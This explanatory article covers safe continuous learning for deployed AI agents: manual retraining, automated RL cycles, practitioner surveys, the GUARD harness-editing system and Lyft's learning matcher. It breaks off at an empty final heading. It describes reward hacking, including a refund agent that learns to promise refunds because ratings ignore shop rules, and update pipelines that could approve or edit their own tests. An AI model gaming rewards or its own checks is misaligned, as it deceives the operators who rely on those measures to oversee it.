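# Safe continuous learning for deployed AI agents: manual retraining and automated reinforcement learning

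## How a deployed agent is updated, and where people take part

An AI agent is a language model or other decision-making program that takes actions over several steps. For example, a customer service agent might look up an order, read the result, issue a refund and write to the customer. An agent's behaviour depends on its weights (the numbers inside the model that training changes) and its harness (the prompts, tools, memory and code around the model).

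Most agents in use do not learn from their work. Transformer's January 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a model's weights stay frozen once its developer releases it, so telling a chatbot that it did well does not change them. To improve an agent, people collect records of failures and then change a prompt or retrain the model. Offline retraining means training on stored data, away from users, and then releasing a new fixed version. Continuous learning (also called "continual learning") means lasting changes to a deployed system in response to its own experience.

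Reinforcement learning (RL), which makes actions followed by a high score more likely, could shorten the update cycle from months to hours. Updates would then use more recent evidence of what customers ask and where the agent fails, but there would be less time to find out whether the new version has become worse at something nobody was measuring.

### What can change after release

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort the possible changes into levels.

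- CL1 is learning within one session. A customer mentions a new address, and the agent uses it for the rest of the chat, because the address sits in the context window, the text that the model can read at one time. When the session ends, the information is gone.
- CL2 adds an external store that persists between sessions while the weights stay fixed. Chatbot memories, files of written instructions ("skills") and searchable document collections belong here.
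- CL3 changes the system's own parameters: its weights, or the architecture that connects its parts.

Harness changes span the last two levels, since adding a skill file is CL2 and rewiring the agent is CL3. They are attractive in practice because a company that rents a model through a proprietary interface cannot change the weights but can still revise instructions, memory and control logic, as *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out. Harness changes can also be easier to review. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), which describes an agent for legal work, each learning step is a versioned edit that a person can read, whereas people have to judge a weight update by testing it. Outsiders benefit only if somebody keeps a record for them, and *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), a paper on agents in credit decisions, finds that self-improving systems generally produce no change record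 meant for third parties, which it calls a governance gap.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning and new version releases from continual learning, because neither adapts continuously and autonomously. By their definition, a company that retrains every week and releases a new fixed model is not doing continual learning, even though what its customers said last week shapes the agent they use this week. The broader definition given above covers both periodic retraining and continuous adaptation, which differ less as the retraining interval shortens.

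In January 2026, Transformer reported a prediction by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Claude's developer, Anthropic, that continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" that year. This has not clearly come true. In August, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel still described it as a future development in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. In October, EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* described it as a central research goal of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, based on a transcript the company has not confirmed. Stored memory has progressed more steadily, and *When Memories Get Good* predicts that it will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough.

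### One agent, retrained by hand

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The shop logs each conversation, the tools the agent used and any thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. By this point, someone has already decided what to keep and which personal data to delete.

The next step is diagnosis, and there is usually little feedback to work from. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that answers questions from more than 30,000 NVIDIA employees. In three months it received 495 thumbs-down ratings. Users seldom left feedback, were more likely to do so when annoyed, and rarely explained their ratings. The team worked out the causes partly by hand. In 26 cases the system had sent the question to the wrong specialist component. For example, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays,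 when the answer was in company policy. Bad rephrasing of the question caused an estimated 3.2% more of the complaints, based on about half the sample. The team then trained components to fix both faults, which together account for less than a tenth of the complaints.

A person at the shop has to make the same kind of judgement, including whether retraining is the right fix. If the problem is a missing policy document, for example, the fix is to add the document.

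If the agent needs retraining, staff select and label the conversations to train on, which can be the slowest step. At the rental platform Airbnb, a language model suggests replies to human support staff. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that preparing labels offline, partly in spreadsheets, stretched each update of this model to three months.

Engineers then train the agent, but training on new data alone risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning degrades performance on older tasks (Shan, Li and Sompolinsky, 2026, *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks*). A common remedy is to mix old examples with the new. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the precision of document retrieval was 8% higher on historical data and 4% higher on recent data than with new data alone.

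The result is a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights. It has to pass a release gate, the tests and approvals required before users get a new version. Engineers run the old and new versions on the same held-out conversations, and a manager reads the comparison and decides whether to release the new version. *LLM Evolution as an Industry-Scale Ecosystem* (2026) describes a fuller gate that tracks regressions in capability, safety and cost before a staged release, with rollback (returning users to an earlier version) ready in case of problems.

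Airbnb cut its retraining cycle from three months to a week while still retraining offline. As they served customers, forty support staff recorded which of two suggested replies they preferred, whether they used it, whether the retrieved documents were relevant and what knowledge was missing. A second language model filtered out poor examples. The share of relevant documents among the top 75 results rose from 0.634 to 0.708. A model trained on the old kind of labels reached 0.670, but the test set came from the new labelling process, so some of the gap between the two trained models may reflect a better fit to the new labels. Still, much of the delay evidently came from collecting labels, and a company can remove that delay without RL.

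### Policy, reward and the update rule

RL replaces the labelled example with a score. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions; for a language model, that is its weights together with its context. The reward signal is the number that scores its behaviour in training, such as a thumbs-up. The basic method, the policy gradient, appears in Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, in this form (lightly simplified):

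$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\,(R_i - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the expected reward, $\theta$ the weights, $s$ the situation, and $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s)$ the probability that the policy gives to action $a_i$. $R_i$ is the reward that followed the action, and $b$ is a baseline, roughly the reward expected in that situation. The last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. Each action moves the weights in that direction if its reward is above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it is below.

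In a simplified example, the shop's agent has one adjustable number, $\theta$, and two ways to open a refund conversation: it can promise the money at once or check the order first. It promises with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$, $p$ is 50%, and the last factor in the formula is $1-p = 0.5$ for a promise and $-p = -0.5$ for a check. The agent handles four requests, promising in two and checking in two, and its reward is the customer's thumbs-up. Both promises and one check earn 1. The other check, with an impatient customer, earns 0. The average reward, 0.75, is the baseline.

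Each promise contributes $0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.125$. The check the customer liked contributes $0.25 \times (-0.5) = -0.125$, and the one the customer disliked contributes $-0.75 \times (-0.5) = 0.375$. These add up to 0.5, an average of 0.125, so with a step size of 1, $\theta$ moves to 0.125 and the probability of promising a refund rises from 50% to 53.1%. If customers keep rating in the same pattern, the probability reaches about 76% after ten updates and about 87% after twenty.

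This sum leaves out the shop's rules on who is owed a refund. That omission makes reward hacking possible, where a system raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Airbnb's data show a similar but milder problem in training on stored preferences. When Zhao and colleagues trained on the replies that staff preferred, the helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. Keeping only replies that staff had used raised the citation score to 0.137 but lost part of the gain in helpfulness.

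The formula averages over actions that the current policy takes, so it needs on-policy data, which is produced by the same version of the model that is being trained. After an update, earlier conversations become off-policy because they record the choices of a slightly different agent. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, tolerates a small mismatch. It weights each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one (0.531/0.5, or about 1.06, for a promise after the first update) and clips that ratio to limit how much one batch can change the policy. Developers can also generate new data with the updated model. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training cycle for an agent that operates graphical interfaces, in which the latest model produces the data for each new round. An agent that learns from live customers needs frequent releases partly because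 the method requires fresh on-policy data.

PPO also needs an estimate of the baseline, usually from a second network about as large as the model itself. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without it. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

For four attempts with rewards 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success scores +0.58 and the failure scores −1.73. If every attempt earns the same reward, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Zhang and colleagues warn that these group estimates can be noisy. In live service, a customer also asks for a refund only once, so the shop needs simulated customers or a replay of the case with stand-in tools to get four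 attempts at the same request.

### The same agent in an automated cycle

In an automated RL cycle, the deployed version handles requests. A program turns the outcomes into rewards, a training job computes the update, and a test suite runs on the new checkpoint. If the checkpoint passes, it replaces the old one and starts producing the next batch of data. The makers of Cursor, a coding assistant, have run such a cycle in about five hours.

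People still make decisions in such a cycle, but they make most of them once, beforehand, and software then applies them on every turn.

| Stage | What a person decides in the manual cycle | What a person decides in the automated cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Logs | Which conversations to keep, which personal data to delete | The same rules, written once as code |
| Diagnosis | Why the agent failed, and whether to retrain at all | Nothing each time; the reward takes the place of diagnosis |
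| Data selection | Which conversations become training examples | Filters, set in advance |
| Training | When to train, and on what mix of old and new data | Schedule, data mix and step size, set in advance |
| Tests | What to test, and what the results mean | Tests and pass mark, set in advance |
| Approval | Whether this version may serve customers | The same, or only the threshold for automatic approval |
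| Release | How many customers get it first, and when to roll back | Conditions for release and rollback, set in advance |

The most serious loss is in the second row. A person reading transcripts will notice if an agent promises refunds to everyone, but a count of thumbs-up ratings only measures whether customers are pleased. Twenty updates take a little over four days at five-hour intervals, but would take five years at Airbnb's old pace. This comparison is rough because a real release bundles many small training steps. What matters is how much training happens between one human reading of the transcripts and the next.

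### How often, and on whose authority

How often a deployed agent is updated does not determine whether a person must authorize the update. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) separates authorization (who may change the shared agent) from proposal, validation and scoping (which users receive the change). In *Agent Gym* (2026), an expert describes a correction in ordinary language, the system turns it into a candidate rule and checks it, and the rule takes effect only after a person explicitly approves it. These updates can happen as often as the expert has time. In Airbnb's weekly pipeline, people supply the labels and check a sample, but the four steps that Zhao and colleagues list for the pipeline itself (filtering, retraining, evaluation and redeployment) include no human sign-off on the finished model.

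Three terms describe how much people are involved. With a human in the loop, people review each update. For example, the shop's manager reads every proposed change before it reaches customers. With a human on the loop, people supervise the process and control release but do not review each update. In a closed loop, no person takes part once the process is running. *OpenLoopEvolve* (2026) describes a closed loop for updating the written policies that guide an agent through long tasks. When there is enough feedback, the system creates a candidate policy, validates it, releases it, and rolls it back if performance drops. In its ethics guidelines for AI, the European Commission also uses the first two terms, along with "human-in-command", but for oversight of AI systems generally.

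The technical literature uses "closed loop" more loosely, which can mislead. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) requires an autonomous learning loop to run without human intervention, which matches the strict sense of the term. But Shukla and colleagues call NVIDIA's system "closed-loop" and credit human-in-the-loop feedback in the same abstract. They mean that data from use flows back into training, which is true of nearly every system that learns from its users and doesn't specify who approves the result.

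Having a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee a real check. A manager who approves forty updates a day may have read none of them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) emphasizes separation of powers, meaning that whoever or whatever proposes a lasting update should not be able to approve it, and that a change to the tests themselves needs approval from an authority that the update cannot alter. In the shop's case, the training job must not have permission to edit the pass mark.

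Frequent updates leave little time for testing. Pacchiardi and colleagues think a learning system should ideally be tested after every change, but judge this infeasible when changes are frequent and differ from user to user. They propose evaluating how behaviour changes across versions as well as testing single versions. Patel concludes that monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense for regulators if a model changes every day, because there is no longer a distinct moment between training and deployment at which to inspect it. A five-hour cycle can produce 144 versions in a 30-day month. A monthly inspector could examine the version then in service, but would have to rely on the company's records for the other 143.

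## What a survey of deployed agents shows about current practice

Most teams that run AI agents do not train the models inside them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025 to learn how companies build the agents they use. They began with teams they knew at large technology companies, then recruited more widely. Fourteen of the 20 agents were in production and six were in pilot use, handling work that ranged from insurance claims to chemical data. The survey received 306 responses, and the researchers kept the 86 about systems in production or pilot use.

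The main figures come from these two groups separately, and every survey question was optional, so some rest on few answers.

- Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams use closed models, whose developers rent out access but keep the weights.
- Fourteen of the 20 (70%) use off-the-shelf models without tuning any weights. Five fine-tune models on examples, and one, in biomedical research, uses models trained with RL.
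- Fifteen of the 20 (75%) have no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They rely on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on live users.
- Of 53 survey respondents, 79% write their prompts by hand, more than half of them with help from a language model. Only 9% use software that optimizes prompts.
- Of 31 survey respondents, 74% have people check the agent's outputs.

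The 20 teams were not a random sample, since most were in the Americas and company policy determined who could talk. Even in a random sample, 14 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share from about 46% to 88%. Pan and colleagues advise reading the results as qualitative evidence of how teams work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

Pan and colleagues summarize the 74% figure as agents depending "primarily" on human evaluation, but respondents could select several methods, and 52% also use a language model as a judge. The figure describes people checking what an agent produces, such as an engineer reading a suggested fix before applying it. It does not measure how many teams require a person to approve a new version of the agent.

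### What later surveys change

Later surveys are larger but less selective. LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, collected 1,340 responses in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering*, and 57% of respondents had agents in production. Notion, Amplify and Vercel collected 1,053 responses in May and June 2026 from people who build with AI, whether or not they run agents. *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026) presents further results from that survey, including the evaluation figures in the last column below.

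| | Pan and colleagues, 2025 | LangChain, late 2025 | Notion, Amplify and Vercel, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight tuning | 6 of 20 teams, one of them with RL | 57% do not fine-tune | 26% fine-tune, 22% use RL |
| Human review | 74% | 59.8% | 61% |
| Language model as judge | 52% | 53.3% | 41% |
| Fixed test set | 5 of 20 teams | 52.4% | 27% |

Prompting is still the most common way to change a model's behaviour, at 80% in mid-2026, and human review is still the most common way to evaluate it. The 22% figure for RL is harder to reconcile with the interviews. RL may well have spread since 2025, but the surveys had different respondents and questions, and a founder experimenting with RL on a prototype counts towards the 22%.

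Amplify Partners found that 41% of respondents were fine-tuning in 2025, compared with 26% in 2026. The apparent fall may partly reflect a change in the answer options, since the 2025 figure included some respondents using reinforcement methods, and in 2026 respondents could select reinforcement learning as a separate technique. Yaron also reports that 48% have no fine-tuning pipeline.

### Why teams leave the weights alone

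The interviewed teams gave two direct reasons: tuning takes a lot of work, and they have to repeat it when the underlying model changes. Two teams added that existing models already did what they needed. Other explanations are plausible but rest more on inference.

Lack of access to the weights is one of these. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they chose models by testing the most capable ones available, and that running costs were small compared with the cost of expert labour. A company that rents a model can still tune it, but only in the ways its provider offers. Six teams tune weights and only three use open models, so at least three of the six must use closed models. Some may use a provider's tuning service, and others may run a tuned open model alongside the closed one.

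Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of one model. Its successor has different weights, so a team that upgrades has to fine-tune again. In the 2025 survey by Amplify Partners, more than half of respondents updated their models at least monthly, and 17% did so weekly. A team on Airbnb's old three-month cycle could find that its base model was out of date before the tuned version reached users. Teams also have to fine-tune again when they change provider, and customer telemetry in Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* shows that organizations increasingly use several providers.

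Prompts are fragile too, because teams fit their prompts, tests and surrounding code to the behavior of one model. A newer model can break the workflow even if it is more capable, so one team that builds software-development assistants keeps an older model running alongside the new one. A prompt may need repair after an upgrade, but its advantage is that the repair does not require a training run.

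Practitioners also said they prefer methods they can control and interpret. Sixteen of the 20 teams set the sequence of tasks in advance, and 68% of survey respondents' agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Few teams use automatic prompt optimizers, and Pan and colleagues speculate that the extra engineering may put them off.

The interviews offer limited evidence that a shortage of data keeps teams from fine-tuning. Pan and colleagues describe prompting as more "sample-efficient", meaning that it needs fewer examples, but when they detail what teams said about tuning, they discuss effort and upgrades. The closest evidence is that three teams fine-tune only for business clients that have suitable data and can justify the cost. LangChain suggests that the expense of collecting and labelling data and maintaining the training system restricts fine-tuning to specialized uses,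 but this is its interpretation of the survey. NVIDIA's employee assistant does show how little labelled failure data a large deployment can yield.

Feedback can also arrive too late. One interviewed team runs an agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval for treatment. The team learns of mistakes only through their consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients. The team did not link this late feedback to RL, but it is natural to infer that it discourages RL, which cannot score an action until there is an outcome to score. Coding agents are an exception, because a compiler and a test suite can check the code immediately.

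Missing benchmarks matter most when a team wants to automate updates. Two teams spent months collecting and labelling test data because their fields had no public data. A third team provides communication services with different tools and dialogue for each client, so no single test works for every client. The 19 practitioners interviewed for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) face a related difficulty because the qualities they have to assess depend on context and are often hard to define. A person can make a reasonable judgement from a few dozen transcripts, but an automated release gate needs tests and a pass mark. A team without them cannot safely automate its updates, even if it has open weights and plenty of data.

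Three of the four interviewed teams with strict limits on response time tune their models' weights. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that teams are more willing to maintain a tuned model when a general-purpose one is too slow.

### Editing the text around a frozen model

A team can improve its agent by editing the harness, without changing the model's weights. Suppose the online shop's agent starts promising refunds on orders that are too old to qualify. Someone adds an instruction to check the order date first, tests the new prompt on some old conversations and deploys it, so the change takes effect with the next customer.

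Text edits are easier to review than weight updates because a reader can connect an edit to a particular failure and undo it without affecting the rest. A weight update changes many numbers, each of which contributes to many behaviours, so a reviewer can't find a single number that makes the agent promise refunds, for example.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows how readable edits can help people diagnose failures. The researchers tested three automatic methods of harness editing on sequences of tasks that changed without warning. After one method edited the agent's prompt for database work, the agent became worse at unrelated requests that required it to ask the user for missing details. The researchers read the prompt and found the likely cause, a new instruction to explore a database before acting, which the agent applied everywhere.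 Reading the edit alone would not have been enough, though, because the instruction was sensible for databases and only a test on other tasks revealed the damage.

Automatic editing can also remove behaviour that the agent learned from earlier edits. In another sequence, the agent learned to ask for missing details, which it did in 29.8% of the relevant test runs. The next tasks supplied every detail and penalized needless questions, so the editing method rewrote the instructions to favour immediate action. The agent then asked in only 11.2% of runs, and its accuracy on the earlier kind of request fell by 13 percentage points. Averaged over all the sequences, agents edited by the three methods still finished 1.4 to 3.7 points above the unedited agent. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports a similar problem on a separate benchmark, where gains shrank as tasks changed and no method did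 consistently well.

#### How GUARD edits a harness

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *GUARD*, describe a system from Google Cloud that tries to automate harness editing without these losses. GUARD keeps the model frozen and edits files of instructions, skills and memories. It has no access to correct answers and works in rounds:

1. Before a practice task, a language model reads the request and the available tools, and writes a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. For a refund, these might include "the order number exists" and "the reply respects the refund period".
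2. The agent attempts the task. Software checks the requirements it can verify in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and a language model judges the others from the record of the run.
3. In the Analyze step, GUARD compares the current harness with the previous one and ranks the requirements by how urgently they need attention.
4. In the Propose step, a language model writes at least two alternative edits. GUARD scores them on the same tasks and selects the best, with a penalty for each task that an edit makes worse.
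5. In the Gate step, GUARD adopts the selected edit only if its gains outweigh its damage. It records rejected edits so that the next round does not repeat them.

The ranking in the Analyze step separates new damage from old weaknesses. If $o_{\text{prev}}$ and $o_{\text{now}}$ are the shares of runs that satisfied a requirement under the previous and current harness, then

$$\text{priority} = \max(0,\; o_{\text{prev}} - o_{\text{now}}) + (1 - o_{\text{now}}).$$

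With one run per harness, a requirement scores 2 if the last edit broke it, 1 if it has never worked, and 0 if it works now. GUARD marks requirements that score 0 as rules to preserve.

The gate compares the average change in score with the harm to individual tasks. Suppose an edit raises the scores on three of ten tasks by 40 points each, lowers one by 50 and leaves the rest unchanged. The average rises by $(120 - 50)/10 = 7$ points and the harm is $50/10 = 5$, so the edit passes the basic test. If the edit lowered two scores by 50 points each, the average would still rise by 2, but the harm would be 10 and GUARD would reject it. GUARD treats drops of up to 15 points as noise. When an edit harms only a few tasks, GUARD can add a condition to the new rule, such as applying it only to refund requests, and test the edit again, with no person approving the result.

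#### What GUARD achieved

GUARD raised accuracy from 71.91% to 80.80% on 43 test tasks from a calendar benchmark, with Google's Gemini 4 in every role. The agent fully solved 25 tasks instead of 21, and used 54.5% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes) per task. But 80.80% was the best result from five GUARD configurations that the researchers tried on the same test tasks. The five averaged 77.09%, still above the best competing method's 74.52%. The gate rejected every edit after the first stage of learning, so the whole gain came from that stage. The result is good evidence that GUARD can write useful instructions, but weaker evidence that it can keep improving them.

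The researchers also tested GUARD on changing sequences of tasks like those of Chen and colleagues. Average accuracy rose from 69.92% to 73.22% and did not fall after any of the 12 blocks of training tasks. The best competing method, a prompt optimizer called GEPA, reached 72.40%, a difference of about three of 360 test runs. GUARD had an advantage in this comparison because it kept separate instructions for each recognizable set of tools, while GEPA used one prompt for everything. With a single set of instructions, GUARD scored 72.35%, about the same as GEPA, but still lost none of what it had learned, so its main benefit here appears to be stability.

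Zhang, Kang and colleagues prove that edits that pass the gate never lower GUARD's own review score on the tasks it checks. The proof does not cover new tasks, or anything missing from the checklists. If no checklist mentions the shop's refund period, an edit that makes the agent ignore it can pass. On one benchmark, the reviewer's scores correlated only modestly with the official ones (0.369, where 1 is a perfect correlation), though it usually ranked alternative harnesses in the right order. All the tests used benchmarks, and GUARD stopped editing before the final evaluation, so live customers may expose problems that these experiments could not.

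### The argument for learning after release

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many agents should keep learning after release. Their claim covers what they call measurable deployment, in which an agent cannot learn everything it needs beforehand but still receives a reward signal once it is in use. They give four reasons why such an agent's situation keeps changing:

- The agent's own actions change it. A recommendation system alters its users' tastes, and a shop that refunds easily may attract more refund requests.
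- Outside conditions change, as with the seasons, the market or worn equipment.
- Goals change when managers or regulators want something different.
- New situations arise that training did not include, because the world is more complex than any agent can represent.

They reason from this that no fixed policy available to the agent will remain the best one, so an agent that uses its reward to keep adapting can do better than one that stops. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint gradually rusts, a fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. However, the argument compares the best achievable agents, so it does not guarantee that any particular update is an improvement. It also leaves out any losses from testing whether an update is an improvement.

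Companies already adapt their agents by retraining them periodically, and Behdin and colleagues accept this as a legitimate form of learning. They object that people decide when and how it happens. Performance declines until it crosses a threshold that people have set, retraining restores it, and the decline begins again. An agent that starts its own updates could respond sooner, and could respond to changes the company's staff have not noticed. Behdin and colleagues expect the difference to matter most in fields that people understand poorly, such as exploring other planets, or where performance has no upper limit, such as stock trading.

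The reply is less persuasive for a refund agent, whose staff know the business rules and can read its conversations. Airbnb's weekly retraining shows that a company can keep periods of decline short while people still supply the labels. Behdin and colleagues' advice allows for this. They tell practitioners to ask whether feedback continues after release, whether performance falls without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. The last condition does not hold if weekly retraining is cheap and frequent enough to keep up with changes.

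Some of the four changes do not need RL. When the shop shortens its refund period, an employee can write the new rule into the prompt that day, whereas RL would need enough scored conversations to discover it. RL is more useful when nobody can state the right rule, for instance when customers' habits shift gradually. Behdin and colleagues also accept that an agent could in principle learn through its context instead of its weights, but they consider it unresolved whether a limited context is enough.

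#### Poor and delayed rewards

Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to cases where rewards exist and "can be trusted". Their commercial examples fit this condition fairly well. Cursor can see whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, and the ride-hailing company Lyft can see what happens after it matches a driver with a passenger. Coding agents that run tests can also get quick feedback, although code that passes a test doesn't always do the job.

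The insurance agent is a harder case. Behdin and colleagues point out that an agent can still learn from a delayed reward by estimating how promising each intermediate situation is and using changes in that estimate as feedback. For example, a complete set of medical documents might make approval more likely. But these estimates have to come from past outcomes, and the insurer may change its rules before those outcomes arrive. If several agents prepared the claim, it is also unclear which one deserves the credit. The argument may therefore extend to some delayed rewards, but it gives little reason to expect an agent to update quickly when outcomes take a long time to arrive.

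Behdin and colleagues say that an agent that receives no reward has nothing to learn from. When rewards are only sometimes visible, a second model can estimate the missing ones. The researchers acknowledge that this approach lacks the usual mathematical guarantees in the open-ended settings they consider, and the agent may learn to exploit the second model's errors.

Behdin and colleagues list click-through rates, revenue and acceptance of suggestions as reliable feedback that companies already have. A company can count these accurately and still reward the wrong behaviour, as the shop does with its thumbs-up ratings. Those ratings are immediate and plentiful, but they do not meet the condition of trust, so the argument for continuous learning does not apply to the shop until it finds a better reward.

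## Lyft: a matching system that learns while it operates

The ride-hailing company Lyft has a better reward signal than the online shop because it can record whether a ride took place and what the driver earned. In 2021 it began using these records to update its system for matching drivers with riders while the system was running. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes Lyft's system as the first documented ride-hailing matcher to learn in real time. Earlier systems learned from stored data and then used the same estimates for long periods, such as a week. Lyft's matcher does not use a language model.

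Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the waiting requests and available drivers and matches them as a batch. Suppose rider 1 is three minutes from driver A and two from driver B. Rider 2, who requests a ride a minute later, is ten minutes from A and five from B. If Lyft sends the nearest available driver to each rider in turn, B goes to rider 1 and the two pickups take 12 minutes in total. If Lyft waits and matches both riders together, the pickups take 8 minutes in total.

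The software gives each possible rider-driver pair a weight and finds the set of pairs with the highest total weight, with at most one rider per driver. Engineers had long improved matching by adjusting these weights by hand. The RL system calculates the weights from what it has learned about drivers' earnings.

### How the system values a match

Lyft models the problem around a single driver:

- The state, $s$, is the driver's place and time, together with supply and demand nearby.
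- The action, $a$, is to serve a particular request or stay idle.
- The reward, $r$, is what the driver earns from the trip, or zero when idle.

The value of a state, $V(s)$, is what an average driver in that place and at that time can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate from those two is $225. The weight of a match is its advantage, which adds the fare to the change in the driver's prospects:

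$$\Delta(s,a) = r + (1-p)\left(\gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

Here $s'$ is the driver's state at the destination, $d$ the length of the trip, $p$ the probability of a cancellation, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later earnings count for less.

For example, suppose a rider downtown wants a $20 trip to the airport. Driver A is downtown, three minutes away. Driver B is in a quieter neighbourhood, four minutes away. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, the weights might be:

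| | Fare | Value at the airport | Value where the driver is now | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver A | $20 | $90 | $100 | $10 |
| Driver B | $20 | $90 | $60 | $50 |

B gets the trip. The rider waits a minute longer, but A is still downtown when the next request comes in, and B moves to a place with better prospects. If A had gone, the next downtown rider might have had to wait for B. When drivers are scarce, repeated choices like sending A can lead to what economists call a wild goose chase, in which long pickups keep drivers on the road without passengers, leaving fewer drivers available and making the next pickups longer.

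### How it learns from each match

After a match, the system corrects its estimate with a temporal-difference update:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma^{d}\,V(s') - V(s)\right)$$

The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, which is the fare plus the estimated value at the destination. The learning rate, $\alpha$, sets how much of that gap to correct. With $\alpha = 0.1$, B's trip raises the value of the quiet neighbourhood from 60 dollars to $60 + 0.1 \times (20 + 90 - 60) = 65$ dollars. In the next cycle, the weight of any trip that takes a driver away from there is 5 dollars lower. A earned nothing while idle, so the value of being downtown falls slightly. The system can learn from a driver's shift before it ends.

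The policy gradient in the refund example changed an action's probability directly. Lyft's update changes the policy indirectly, by changing an estimate that the next batch of matches uses.

Few trips start at exactly the same place and time, so Lyft builds each estimate from broader factors, such as squares on a map, periods of the day and types of vehicle. The value of a state is a weighted sum of the values of these factors, and nearby squares count for more. Engineers set the weights beforehand, and the system learns the values. Azagirre and colleagues considered deep learning, which can represent more complex patterns, but judged it not transparent enough for such a critical system. People can plot the simpler estimates on a map. In San Francisco, only downtown has a high value at night, while on a weekday morning commuting raises values over a much wider area. The estimates also respond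 to unusual events. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, they climbed above the previous week's level and returned to it a few days later.

Azagirre and colleagues call each human driver an "agent" in their mathematics because treating all the matches in a city as one action would create too many combinations. A single program learns one set of values that applies to all drivers, so Lyft does not train a separate AI agent for each one.

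### Testing the whole market at once

An A/B test would mislead Lyft, because the group using the new matcher and the control group using the old one would share drivers. Suppose the new matcher keeps a driver downtown and the next rider there belongs to the control group. That rider gets a quick pickup because of the new matcher, but the pickup counts toward the old matcher's results, so the measured benefit is too small. The measured benefit could also be too large, if the new matcher takes drivers the control group needed. Ordinary A/B tests assume that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. Real World Data Science's *Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning* (2022) explains that matching violates this assumption because each assignment changes where drivers will be later.

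Lyft therefore used switchback experiments, which alternate the whole market between two algorithms. In a simplified version, each region's week consists of 168 one-hour blocks, grouped into consecutive pairs. A random draw decides which hour in each pair uses the new algorithm, and the other hour uses the old one. The following week reverses every assignment, so that both algorithms run in, say, the Friday rush hour. Analysts then compare the hours that used the new algorithm with those that used the old one.

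The effects of earlier matches persist after a switch, because drivers are still where the previous algorithm sent them. Analysts discard the data from just before and just after each switch, but most measures took two to three hours to settle once the new algorithm was on. Lyft concluded that it needed blocks of more than four hours to measure the full effect. That leaves fewer than 42 blocks a week in each region, so experiments have to run longer.

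The main experiment lasted a month in 2021 and covered all of Lyft's regions. Azagirre and colleagues report these results for the new algorithm:

- The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%.
- The share of requests that riders cancelled fell by 3%.
- The share of completed rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%.
- Lyft's internal models put the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year.

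The first three results are some evidence against reward hacking, because they measure things other than drivers' earnings, which were the reward. However, the paper gives no margins of error, and the revenue figure is extrapolated from a short experiment to a whole year. Good matching matters most when drivers are scarce, as they were in this period, so the benefit may have been smaller later. The system also favours trips that take drivers to places where they earn more, so averages could hide losses in particular neighbourhoods.

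The experiment also does not show how much continuous learning contributed. In the control hours, Lyft used its older matching rule, which did not estimate drivers' future earnings in this way, so the results show that the new system as a whole was better, but not that updating the estimates every few seconds was better than updating them weekly. Behdin and colleagues present Lyft's gains as a benefit of continual RL, but testing that claim would require a comparison with the same kind of estimates, retrained periodically.

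### What people controlled

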